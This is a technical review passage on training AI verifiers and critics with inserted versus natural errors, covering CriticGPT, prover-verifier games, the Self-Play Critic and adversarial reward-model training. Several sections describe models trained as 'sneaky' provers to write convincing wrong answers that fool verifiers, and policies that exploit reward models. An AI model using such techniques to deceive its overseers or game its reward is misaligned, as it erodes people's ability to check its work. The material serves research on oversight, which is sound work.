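Those scores make newer summaries look harder to check than they are, because the researchers chose articles whose summaries existing fact-checkers had disagreed on. Some of the source passages were also designed to trick summarisers. Better prompting helped considerably. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in Bao and colleagues' tests, where the prompt had no examples of errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 79.5% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for o3-mini with a prompt that includes human-annotated examples of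 errors.

Training on simple planted errors still transfers badly to natural errors in some settings. *PARALLAX* (2026) trained probes on a language model's internal state, using four kinds of edit, including swapped names, altered numbers and negations. On RAGTruth, a set of natural errors in text based on supplied documents, the probes scored between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

*HalluPeer* (2026) found better transfer with errors that a language model planted in scientific peer reviews. Changing the model that planted the test errors moved the main detection score by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The best fact-checker also caught all 20 natural errors that people found in 1,161 real reviews.

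But it wrongly flagged 22.1% of the error-free cases. If that rate applies to whole reviews, it raised about 250 false alarms alongside the 20 correct warnings. Because there were so few natural errors, the true detection rate could be as low as 83%.

Label quality also remains a problem. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that noisy labels reduced performance on answers based on retrieved documents, and that an ordinary prompted judge was competitive with specialised methods.

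*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) directly tests whether a detector trained on one model's errors can catch those of other models. The detector learned to mark errors in mathematical answers by GPT-4o-mini. It also worked well on answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but less well on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The experiment didn't include a detector trained on Gemini's errors, so it can't show whether different training would have helped.

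*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained a probe on the output of each of five language models and tested every probe on text from all five. The probes transferred well, and those trained on larger models did better on every model's text. But each probe also read the internal state of the model whose errors it had learned from, so the larger models may have supplied more useful internal information instead of more useful errors. Training all the probes on the same model's internal state, while varying only whose errors they learned from, would separate these two effects.

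## CriticGPT and bugs inserted by people

Programs and prompted models planted most of the errors in the experiments on code and summaries, but OpenAI paid programmers to plant them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used the results to train CriticGPT, a critic that comments on Python code written by ChatGPT. They wanted it to help the contractors whose ratings are used to train ChatGPT, because contractors overlook mistakes. CriticGPT started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint as the ChatGPT model it checked.

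### How contractors inserted the bugs

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python. They inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. In the paper's example, ChatGPT's function builds several separate empty lists. The edited version makes one empty list and repeats it. The output looks the same at first, but adding an item to one list now adds it to all of them.

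Leike, a co-author of the CriticGPT paper, had already described the basic idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* as a way to measure progress: put a known flaw in a real answer, then see whether people find it more often with a model's help. He acknowledged that people tend to plant flaws that are not very hard to find.

To get harder bugs, McAleese and colleagues had the contractors test each one on a critic and keep it only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They updated this critic twice, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many to get past an early CriticGPT. The team did not enforce the rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder for critics and the researchers to find.

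The rule is less demanding than it may sound. If a critic catches a bug with probability $c$ on each independent attempt, the bug passes with probability

$$1-c^3.$$

A bug that the critic catches half the time passes the rule 88% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time. The rule mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always catches. This suits the training method, which uses differences between critiques of the same code.

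An audience member at Leike's talk raised another concern, that a model might learn to recognise edited answers whether or not the edits made them wrong. McAleese and colleagues checked for obvious signs of editing by training classifiers to tell edited code from original code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better. So the edits left no obvious signs, but a large model could still have used subtle ones as well as the bugs themselves.

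### Why a known bug gives cleaner labels

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the edited code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth came from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or invented problems, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

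Without a known bug, ranking critiques is much harder. One critique may make an obscure claim that takes an hour to check. All of them may miss the same serious bug, and the contractor may miss it too. Many answers have no serious bug, which leaves little to compare except style and minor complaints. A contractor who inserted the bug can easily tell which critiques found it, which gives the ranking a definite basis.

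McAleese and colleagues had two contractors judge the same critiques. The contractors agreed more often on whether a critique caught the inserted bug than on its other qualities. They often disagreed about which critique was better overall when the code was ordinary low-rated code, but they agreed significantly more when it had an inserted bug with a description.

A simple model shows why this matters for training. Suppose each contractor independently picks the better of two critiques with probability $1-e$. Two contractors then agree with probability $A=(1-e)^2+e^2$, which rearranges to

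$$(1-2e)^2=2A-1.$$

If contractors make mistakes at rate $e$, any real preference in the data shrinks to $1-2e$ times its true size. To detect a small preference as reliably as it would with perfect contractors, the reward model needs about $1/(2A-1)$ times as many comparisons, where $A$ is the rate at which two contractors agree. At hypothetical agreement rates of 80% and 60%, it would need 1.7 and 5 times as many, respectively. More data would not correct a bias that the contractors shared, such as a liking for confident critiques.

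### Two kinds of test bug

The researchers tested critics on inserted bugs kept out of training and on natural bugs from ChatGPT's ordinary training data. For the natural bugs, they chose poorly rated programming answers in which the rater had pointed out a clear problem.

| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Contractors | ChatGPT |
| How they were selected | A critic missed them at least once in three attempts | A rater had already caught them |
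| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Severity | Higher on average | Lower on average |
| Similarity to most training examples | High | Lower |

Neither set is a fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes. People wrote the inserted bugs, and the natural set leaves out every bug that raters missed, which are the ones where raters most need a critic. Good results on the natural set therefore show that a critic can find real mistakes, but not how many of those raters missed it would find.

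### Results on inserted and natural bugs

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred critiques by models to those by other contractors more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary prompted ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than people did, although the people spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference in bugs caught mostly to people writing fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

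On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The lead over people was smaller than on inserted bugs, but CriticGPT wasn't necessarily worse at finding natural bugs, because people also found them easier. These percentages measure preferences, not detection rates. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes part of the lead over ChatGPT to fewer trivial complaints and invented problems.

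ChatGPT was also an uneven comparison because it was trained with far more data and computing. The researchers therefore trained another version on a subset of ChatGPT's usual data, with a training length and settings closer to CriticGPT's. On natural bugs, CriticGPT found more of the problems than this version did and made fewer false claims. Training mostly on inserted bugs thus carried over to natural ones. But this version had learned from ordinary ChatGPT data, so some of CriticGPT's advantage may come from practice at writing critiques, whatever the source of the bugs.

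CriticGPT's gains over the full ChatGPT were larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. According to McAleese and colleagues, it learned to leave out many types of error that were less common among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attribute to CriticGPT's greater caution and smaller training budget.

Those comparisons used the critic as it came out of reinforcement learning. For the main results, the team added a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one by its reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. This generally improved results on both kinds of bug, so the critic may have been able to detect some of the problems it had left out.

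The team also estimated how much larger ChatGPT would have to be to match CriticGPT without the special training. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and extending that trend suggested that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the largest model tested, and it applies only to inserted bugs, the kind on which CriticGPT had mostly trained. Matching CriticGPT on natural bugs could take a much smaller increase in compute.

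In another test, CriticGPT examined answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

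The two percentages may not be comparable, because the first counts only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total. Contractors may also have believed some false criticisms. Still, CriticGPT was useful for picking out answers to recheck, even on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

An early version of CriticGPT was less useful on hard competition problems. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to each problem and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and critiques did not help them significantly. This version wrote one critique per solution without the search, so the final version might have done better.

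### Training without inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without inserted bugs, using only rankings of critiques of unmodified ChatGPT code. All the errors in that code were natural, and they came from the kind of model the critic was meant to check. These critics did much worse than critics trained with inserted bugs on both test sets, including the one with natural errors, so natural errors are not always better training data.

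The researchers suspect that the reward model was worse because contractors disagreed about unmodified code. In mathematics, too, cleaner labels accounted for a large part of the difference between verifiers. A natural error adds little to training if the labeller doesn't notice it, so a less realistic error with a reliable label can improve the critic more.

The experiment doesn't settle whether natural or inserted bugs are better when both have good labels. Inserting bugs also raised the share of examples with a serious error and made the errors harder, and any of these changes could have helped. The researchers trained the critics on a limited compute budget, and more comparisons might have averaged out some of the contractors' disagreements. GPT-4 did the scoring, using the same questions as the contractors, and the researchers did not follow up with human evaluations.

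A fairer comparison would train one critic on inserted bugs and another on natural bugs of similar severity, and show contractors a description of the bug in both cases. McAleese and colleagues had natural bugs with descriptions but used them for testing. If the two critics did equally well on natural bugs, the advantage of inserted bugs would come from their labels. If the critic trained on natural bugs did better, realism would matter too.

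McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted bugs and natural model errors as a key limitation. They suggest training models to insert subtle errors that are more like the ones models make. This could make the bugs more realistic while keeping the benefit of knowing what they are.

Training critics on planted errors has worked less well than training them on natural ones in a task where natural errors were easier to label. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 billion parameters to detect when a model had misquoted a table or left out part of it. They trained one critic on real mistakes made by Qwen3-8B and labelled by Claude Sonnet 3.7, and another on four types of error inserted by a program.

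The researchers tested both critics on real errors by three models, using three sets of tables. Training on real mistakes raised one critic's F1 score from 69.5 to 78.2, and that critic worked well on other models' answers and unfamiliar tables. The critic trained on planted errors improved on examples from the same model or the same set of tables, but did worse than before on financial tables and on answers by Llama 4 Scout.

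Two differences may explain why natural errors did better in this case. First, a strong model can check a quotation against a table fairly reliably. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was correct about 93% of the time when it also had the answer to the question. Second, a program with four rules produces less varied errors than contractors trying to get errors past a critic.

### Code reviewers since late 2025

OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can search a whole codebase and run code. Trębacz and colleagues do not say whether its training used natural bugs, inserted bugs or both.

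In tests on problems that people had already identified, the reviewer found a larger share of those in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex. Developers also changed the code in response to 53% of its comments on human-written changes, compared with 46% for changes written by Codex. Codex's errors may be harder to catch, or the reviewer may have learned more from human code. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may also miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. The tests don't separate these explanations.

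According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, experienced engineers rated the reviewer's comments for correctness and importance. But Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that such engineers found it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. Trębacz had sometimes dismissed a comment as wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was correct. Inserted bugs were meant to avoid this labelling problem.

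Researchers can also get a reference without planting a bug. In *Sphinx*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o attempt changes that developers had already made to real projects. GPT-4o then compared each attempt with the developers' final code and turned the differences into review comments and a checklist. The researchers trained reviewers on 41,700 such examples because they considered human review comments too noisy. The attempts contain natural errors, but the labels can be wrong because code can differ from the developers' version and still be correct. The accidental bugs that Sonwane and colleagues collected have a more direct reference, since each one broke an existing test.

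In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) tested how far training on weak models' errors carries over to other errors in code. They trained verifiers to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. All the training programs came from weaker models, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the wrong ones passed at most half the tests for the problem. The table gives the percentage of lists in which the verifier picked the correct program. Guessing would score about 32%.

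| Verifier size (parameters) | Weak models, obvious errors | Stronger models, obvious errors | Weak models, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% |

Near misses, which passed 70% to 90% of the tests, were much harder for the verifiers than a change to stronger generators. The 14-billion-parameter verifier lost 21 points on near misses but only 4 on stronger models' obvious errors. The two changes may occur together if stronger models' wrong programs are more often near misses. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not train verifiers on near misses or on stronger models' programs here, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of either loss such training would recover.

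Current models still fail to catch many near misses by coding agents. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a web framework. All the changes passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. At the highest of three effort settings, Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes, Sonnet 5.5 accepted 49% and Haiku 5.5 accepted 51%. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

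These results from prompted models show only how hard the errors were to catch, and the labels were also open to dispute. Shen and colleagues revised 11 of the original 90 labels. For 32 of the 55 code changes labelled wrong, the developers' request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

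## Models trained to fool the verifier

The contractors who inserted bugs for CriticGPT were asked to keep only bugs that a critic had missed at least once. A model can instead be trained to produce such errors, using reinforcement learning that rewards it for wrong answers the verifier accepts. Those answers then become negative examples for training the verifier.

Verifiers without such training can be easy to fool. In *Reward Under Attack*, Mahoney, Keutzer and Gholami (2026) trained models on competition mathematics with process reward models' scores as the reward. The trained models scored above 0.9 but solved fewer than 4% of the problems, and 43% of the gain in reward came from changes in style.

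### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a game of this kind at OpenAI and described it in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They mainly wanted to make a strong model's solutions easier for people to check, but the game also trains a verifier on adversarial errors. A prover model writes solutions to grade-school math problems. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth as much compute as the prover.

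The prompt gives the prover one of two roles. A helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and a sneaky prover tries to write wrong ones that it finds convincing. One set of weights plays both roles. Each round has four steps:

1. Reset the verifier to its starting weights.
2. Train it on a mixture of solutions from the initial model and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
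3. Reset the prover to its starting weights and train it in both roles against the new verifier.
4. Add the new prover's solutions to the mixture for the next round.

The number of solutions per problem stays constant, so new solutions replace some of the old ones. The prover and verifier train on separate sets of problems, all with known answers. Because the verifier's training restarts each round, later verifiers differ from earlier ones only in the solutions they learned from. In round 0, all the solutions come from the initial model, so the first verifier learns only from natural errors.

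The verifier gives each solution $y$ to a problem $x$ a score $V(x,y)$, which can be any real number. For a correct solution $y^+$ and a wrong solution $y^-$ to the same problem, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(V(x,y^+)-V(x,y^-)\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,y)^2\big].$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that $y^+$ is the correct one. The first term is small when the correct solution scores much higher than the wrong one. Adding ten points to the score of every solution to a problem would not change this term, so the second term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the scores near zero.

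The prover's reward depends on its role, on whether its answer is correct, and on the verifier's score. Let $h$ be 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role, and let $k$ be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Let $V'(x,y)$ be the solution's score minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward is

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}h\,k\,V'(x,y)&\text{if }V'(x,y)>0,\\-1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

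Suppose the prover writes four solutions in the sneaky role, and they score 3, 1, −1 and −3, for an average of zero. The first earns a reward of 3 if it is wrong. The second earns −1 if it is correct, because a sneaky prover is supposed to be wrong. The last two earn −1 whether they are right or wrong. An unconvincing solution never earns a positive reward, so the prover has a strong incentive to be convincing in either role.

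### Later verifiers were harder to fool

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. It shared weights with the helpful prover, which might have slowed it down, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role. One used the reward above. Another received the verifier's score for a wrong answer and a fixed penalty for a correct one. A third received the verifier's score whether the answer was right or wrong.

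All three attackers generally took longer to succeed against later verifiers. After round 0, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Against a verifier with a thousandth, two of the three could still find weaknesses until round 4.

The round 0 verifier was trained on natural errors, and later verifiers were trained on a mixture of natural and adversarial errors. All of them were tested against adversarial attacks. Training on adversarial errors made the verifiers harder to fool, even by attackers with rewards that the training game had not used. A full crossed comparison would also test all the verifiers on the same set of natural errors.

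Kirchner and colleagues came close to this with a balanced best-of-$n$ test. They took equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the helpful prover and measured how often the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. This balance keeps a more accurate prover from raising the score by supplying more correct answers. The wrong solutions were natural errors, since the helpful prover was trained to give correct solutions.

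The verifiers' accuracy on this test rose over the rounds. But each verifier judged solutions written by the helpful prover from its own round, and those solutions also became clearer. In a separate test, contractors with 45 seconds per problem judged later solutions more accurately than earlier ones. Some of the verifiers' improvement may therefore have come from solutions being easier to judge.

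The sneaky solutions also became harder to spot. Early in round 1, one answered a question about unsold lemonade with speculation about the seller's motives and relatives. A typical example from late in round 3 is about two people who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. They need three gallons, so each pays $75. The sneaky solution calculates 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875 and rounds up to four gallons. The remaining steps are correct, but they give $100 per person.

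To check for a general trend, the researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution still rated very low. This suggests that the later solutions were mostly sound but contained a local flaw. In a pilot study, people were also worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have contributed.

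### When the game did not work

Verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size gave similar results. Training became unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that is similar to it, but they had not tuned the training settings for every size.

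Changing the reward caused a different problem. In one variant, a solution earned the verifier's score if its correctness matched the prover's role, and received a fixed penalty of −2 otherwise. This gave the prover a strong incentive to get the role right before it became convincing. The number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and didn't start rising again until round 5.

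The likely reason is that the two roles developed different styles. Most correct solutions in the verifier's training set come from the helpful role and most wrong ones from the sneaky role. If 95% of helpful solutions and 5% of sneaky ones are correct, a verifier that only recognises the role by its style will be right 95% of the time without checking any mathematics. It won't be able to tell an ordinary model's right answers from its wrong ones, because the model writes both in the same style.

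Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small classifier to tell the roles apart. With the reward in the equation above, the classifier could distinguish the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but it did little better than guessing in the last round. With the variant reward, it could easily distinguish them throughout. These results support the explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers did not test whether the verifier used the stylistic differences.

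One remedy would be to include equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each role, so that a role's style would not predict correctness. But such a set would be hard to collect late in a round, when the sneaky prover rarely writes a correct solution.

A sneaky prover also has to work out the right answer, at least implicitly, to be sure of avoiding it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) removes this requirement. One model solves the problem, and a second model, the translator, turns an answer into a convincing proof. In its sneaky role, the translator receives the correct answer and argues for a different one.

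### The Self-Play Critic

An answer key can label a whole solution but not its individual steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a game for single steps, the Self-Play Critic (*SPC*). A sneaky generator turns one correct step of a solution into a wrong one. A critic reads the solution through that step, explains its reasoning, and judges whether the last step is correct.

To check that an altered step is really wrong, the model that wrote the solution finishes the problem several times from each version of the step. The altered step is used in the game only if completions from the original step reach the right answer at least 75% of the time and completions from the altered step never do.

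This is a stricter version of Math-Shepherd's completion labels, and it shares their main weakness. A single lucky recovery excludes an altered step, so the game will rarely produce wrong steps that still lead to right answers. An altered step that is true can also pass the test if the solver fails to reach the right answer from it.

The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns 1 if its step passes the test and the critic accepts it, and −1 otherwise. The initial generator produced a valid error in 21.5% of attempts. Training raised this rate to 33.6% in the final generator, but training without the penalty for failing the test lowered it to 12.1%.

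The generator and the critic both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first trained on human-labelled steps from PRM800K, the generator on 13,000 pairs of right and wrong steps and the critic on 21,800 written critiques. So the critic had seen natural errors before the game began.

The initial critic was stronger than the initial generator, and the gap widened after one round. The updated generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the initial critic. Chen and colleagues therefore paired the updated generator with the initial critic in round 2. They then trained the initial critic again on the combined data from both rounds.

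### How much carried over to natural errors

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on natural errors from ProcessBench, PRM800K and DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Each test set had equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, and the critic judged one step at a time. The ProcessBench figures below are averages of the detection and acceptance rates, so they aren't comparable with the usual ProcessBench scores, which require a verifier to locate the first error.

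| Test | Before the game | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps detected | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps detected | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |

The average on PRM800K rose from 71.0% to 75.8%, but most of the gain came from accepting more correct steps. Detection of wrong steps rose by only 2.7 points, which could be noise given that the test had 1,341 of them. On DeltaBench, the average rose from 54.9% to 60.5% even though the critic detected fewer errors than before. DeltaBench has the strongest generators of the three benchmarks, so the game did not raise detection on the benchmark most relevant to stronger models' errors.

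It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the adversarial part of the training. Round 1 accounts for 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained on ProcessBench, and its altered steps came from the initial generator, which had been trained to imitate PRM800K's errors but not to fool a critic. Errors from a generator trained to fool the critic were added only in round 2, which gained 0.9 points on ProcessBench and 3.0 on PRM800K. That round also doubled the training data, so even these gains may not come from better errors.

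Round 1 favoured errors that the critic sometimes missed. The critic judged each altered step four times, and the researchers built training pairs from steps that received both right and wrong verdicts. Without this pairing, the critic reached 75.0% on ProcessBench instead of 76.8%, so most of the round 1 gain did not depend on the pairing.

In another ablation, which varied the opponents, the critic's score fell from 76.8% to 72.0% when both updated players met in round 2, compared with 77.7% for the uneven pairing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the critic overfitted because it won too easily. Neither ablation replaced the altered steps with an equal number of natural errors, the control needed to tell whether adversarial errors are better training data.

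### Training both models in alternation

The Self-Play Critic's players trained on fixed batches of games. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (ICML 2026), the two models instead take turns, each training for five updates while the other stays fixed. Both start as Llama-3.1-8B. The generator alters correct steps from the MATH dataset, and a program compares each altered step with the original to check whether it is wrong, using symbolic and numerical tests where possible.

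The generator receives a reward of 1 for a wrong step that fools the verifier, 0 for a wrong step that the verifier catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. Half of the verifier's training steps are correct ones from the dataset. The rest come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the verifier keeps catching earlier errors.

The generator's errors became harder to spot, as in the prover-verifier game. In one problem, a die changes its faces after the first roll, in a way that depends on whether the roll was odd or even. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll. That probability is 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated both probabilities correctly but averaged them to get 1/4. An odd first roll has a probability of only 1/3, so the right answer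 is

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac29.$$

The trained verifier then guided four solvers, with 12 to 120 billion parameters, on five sets of problems. The paper reports that this verifier beat the best one trained on a static dataset by 3.4 points on average, but the scores listed for the individual problem sets give a lead of 2.3 points.

The same discrepancy affects the claim in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a static verifier, one trained on fixed mistakes, falls behind as solvers improve. The main evidence is the static verifier's low reported average of 72.6% with the solver Gemma-3-27B, but the five scores behind that figure average 79.9%. When the averages are recalculated from the individual scores, the adversarially trained verifier leads the static one by 1.8 to 2.9 points with every solver. Both verifiers remain useful with larger solvers.

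The paper also tests a verifier trained on hard negative examples without the game, which is close to the control missing from the Self-Play Critic. The adversarially trained verifier beat this baseline by 3.3 points with one solver and 5.6 with another, again averaged across the listed scores. These figures measure how often the solver reached the right answer, not how many errors the verifier caught. The adversarially trained verifier also scored highest on a sample of human-labelled steps from PRM800K, so its training carried over to some natural errors.

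Using a larger generator helped more than using a larger verifier. This is only weak evidence that stronger models supply better errors, because the larger model, Llama-2-13B, is a generation older than the 8-billion-parameter model it replaced and not clearly better at mathematics.

### Reward models without an answer key

These games depend on some way to check that the opponent's answer is wrong. General reward models, which predict how much people will like a response, have no answer key. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement between two reward models instead. They trained an attacker to write responses that the target model scores highly and another scores very low. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the other model's, the attacker's reward is

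$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y),$$

provided that $R_1(x,y)$ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker receives a much lower reward. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. With a smaller weight, the attacker could succeed by finding good responses that both models like but one likes more.

Human judges agreed that the attacker's responses were worse than ordinary ones in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on which of three leading reward models was the target. Many were plainly bad, with missing punctuation or passages of nonsense. These flaws were unlike the mistakes in ordinary responses, and the reward models had presumably been trained on few examples of them.

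Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as preferred and an adversarial one as rejected. They trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with a conventional reward model.

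The benefit on ordinary responses was small. The score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policy worse, which the paper attributes to a lack of variety in the attacks. The whole process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that a reward model with strong adversarial training had a higher loss on ordinary held-out data than one with none, yet policies trained with the adversarially trained model were better. A test on ordinary errors can therefore miss the main benefit of adversarial training, which is that an optimiser has fewer weaknesses to exploit.

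### Learning the opponent's habits

A verifier that beats the prover it was trained against may have learned to recognize only the kinds of mistakes that prover makes. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, at a certain kind of equilibrium of the prover-verifier game, the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whoever wrote it. But the proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution to any problem and always finds the best response to the verifier. A real prover explores only some of the possible errors, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the verifier will reject the others.

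The verifier in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem whose conditions were not met. In one solution, the solver used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms did not alternate in sign. The paper suggests that the generator had trouble producing errors of this type. If so, the verifier would have had few examples to learn from.

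Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to others, so different models have different weaknesses. Their method also can't find a bad response that both reward models score highly. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained verifiers against provers that had no assigned role and were rewarded only for high scores. These verifiers became harder for the same kind of prover to fool, but only sometimes became more resistant to attackers with other rewards.

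The verifiers from the main prover-verifier game did become harder for attackers with different rewards to fool. However, those attackers started from the same model as the prover, so they may have shared some of its tendencies. The gains on PRM800K and ProcessBench are better evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that a critic recognises only its opponent's style, because such a critic should not have improved on errors written by other models. But the gains in detection on PRM800K were small, and detection fell for DeltaBench's stronger models.

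Success against one deceptive model is weak evidence of success against others. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions. The verifier was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with no special training for the task, and it accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%. The paper notes that these rates cover only two strategies, not every prover that might adapt to the verifier.

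To measure how far the problem extends, researchers could test the verifiers from every round of the prover-verifier game, at matched acceptance rates, on one fixed set of natural errors by models that had played no part in the game. If detection rose over the rounds along with resistance to attack, the verifiers would have learned something general about wrong solutions. If only resistance rose, training on adversarial errors would still help protect a reward from an optimiser, but developers would also need natural errors to catch ordinary mistakes.

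## Verifiers retrained on the policy's latest outputs

A policy that trains on a verifier's scores tests the verifier in much the same way as a sneaky prover does, although nobody asks the policy for wrong answers. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts earn a high reward and become more common, while those it rejects become rarer. The verifier therefore misses a growing share of the policy's errors, even if the verifier never changes.

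*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a standard formula to explain why the effect can be so strong. Developers usually train a policy $\pi$ to earn a high reward $r$, with a penalty for moving away from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the ideal policy gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

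where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is in the exponent, so when $\beta$ is small, a slight overestimate can make a wrong answer far more likely.

Suppose half the starting policy's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts all of those and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. The reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then multiplies the ratio of accepted to rejected answers by about 148.

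| Per 1,000 answers (rounded) | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 904 |
| Wrong and rejected | 450 | 5 |
| Wrong and accepted | 50 | 90 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 6% |

The policy is now right 90% of the time, yet the same verifier detects only 6% of its errors. A falling detection rate during training therefore doesn't prove that training has gone wrong. Fresh labels are still useful because, as the table shows, the verifier wrongly accepts 90 errors per 1,000 answers from the trained policy, compared with 50 from the starting policy.

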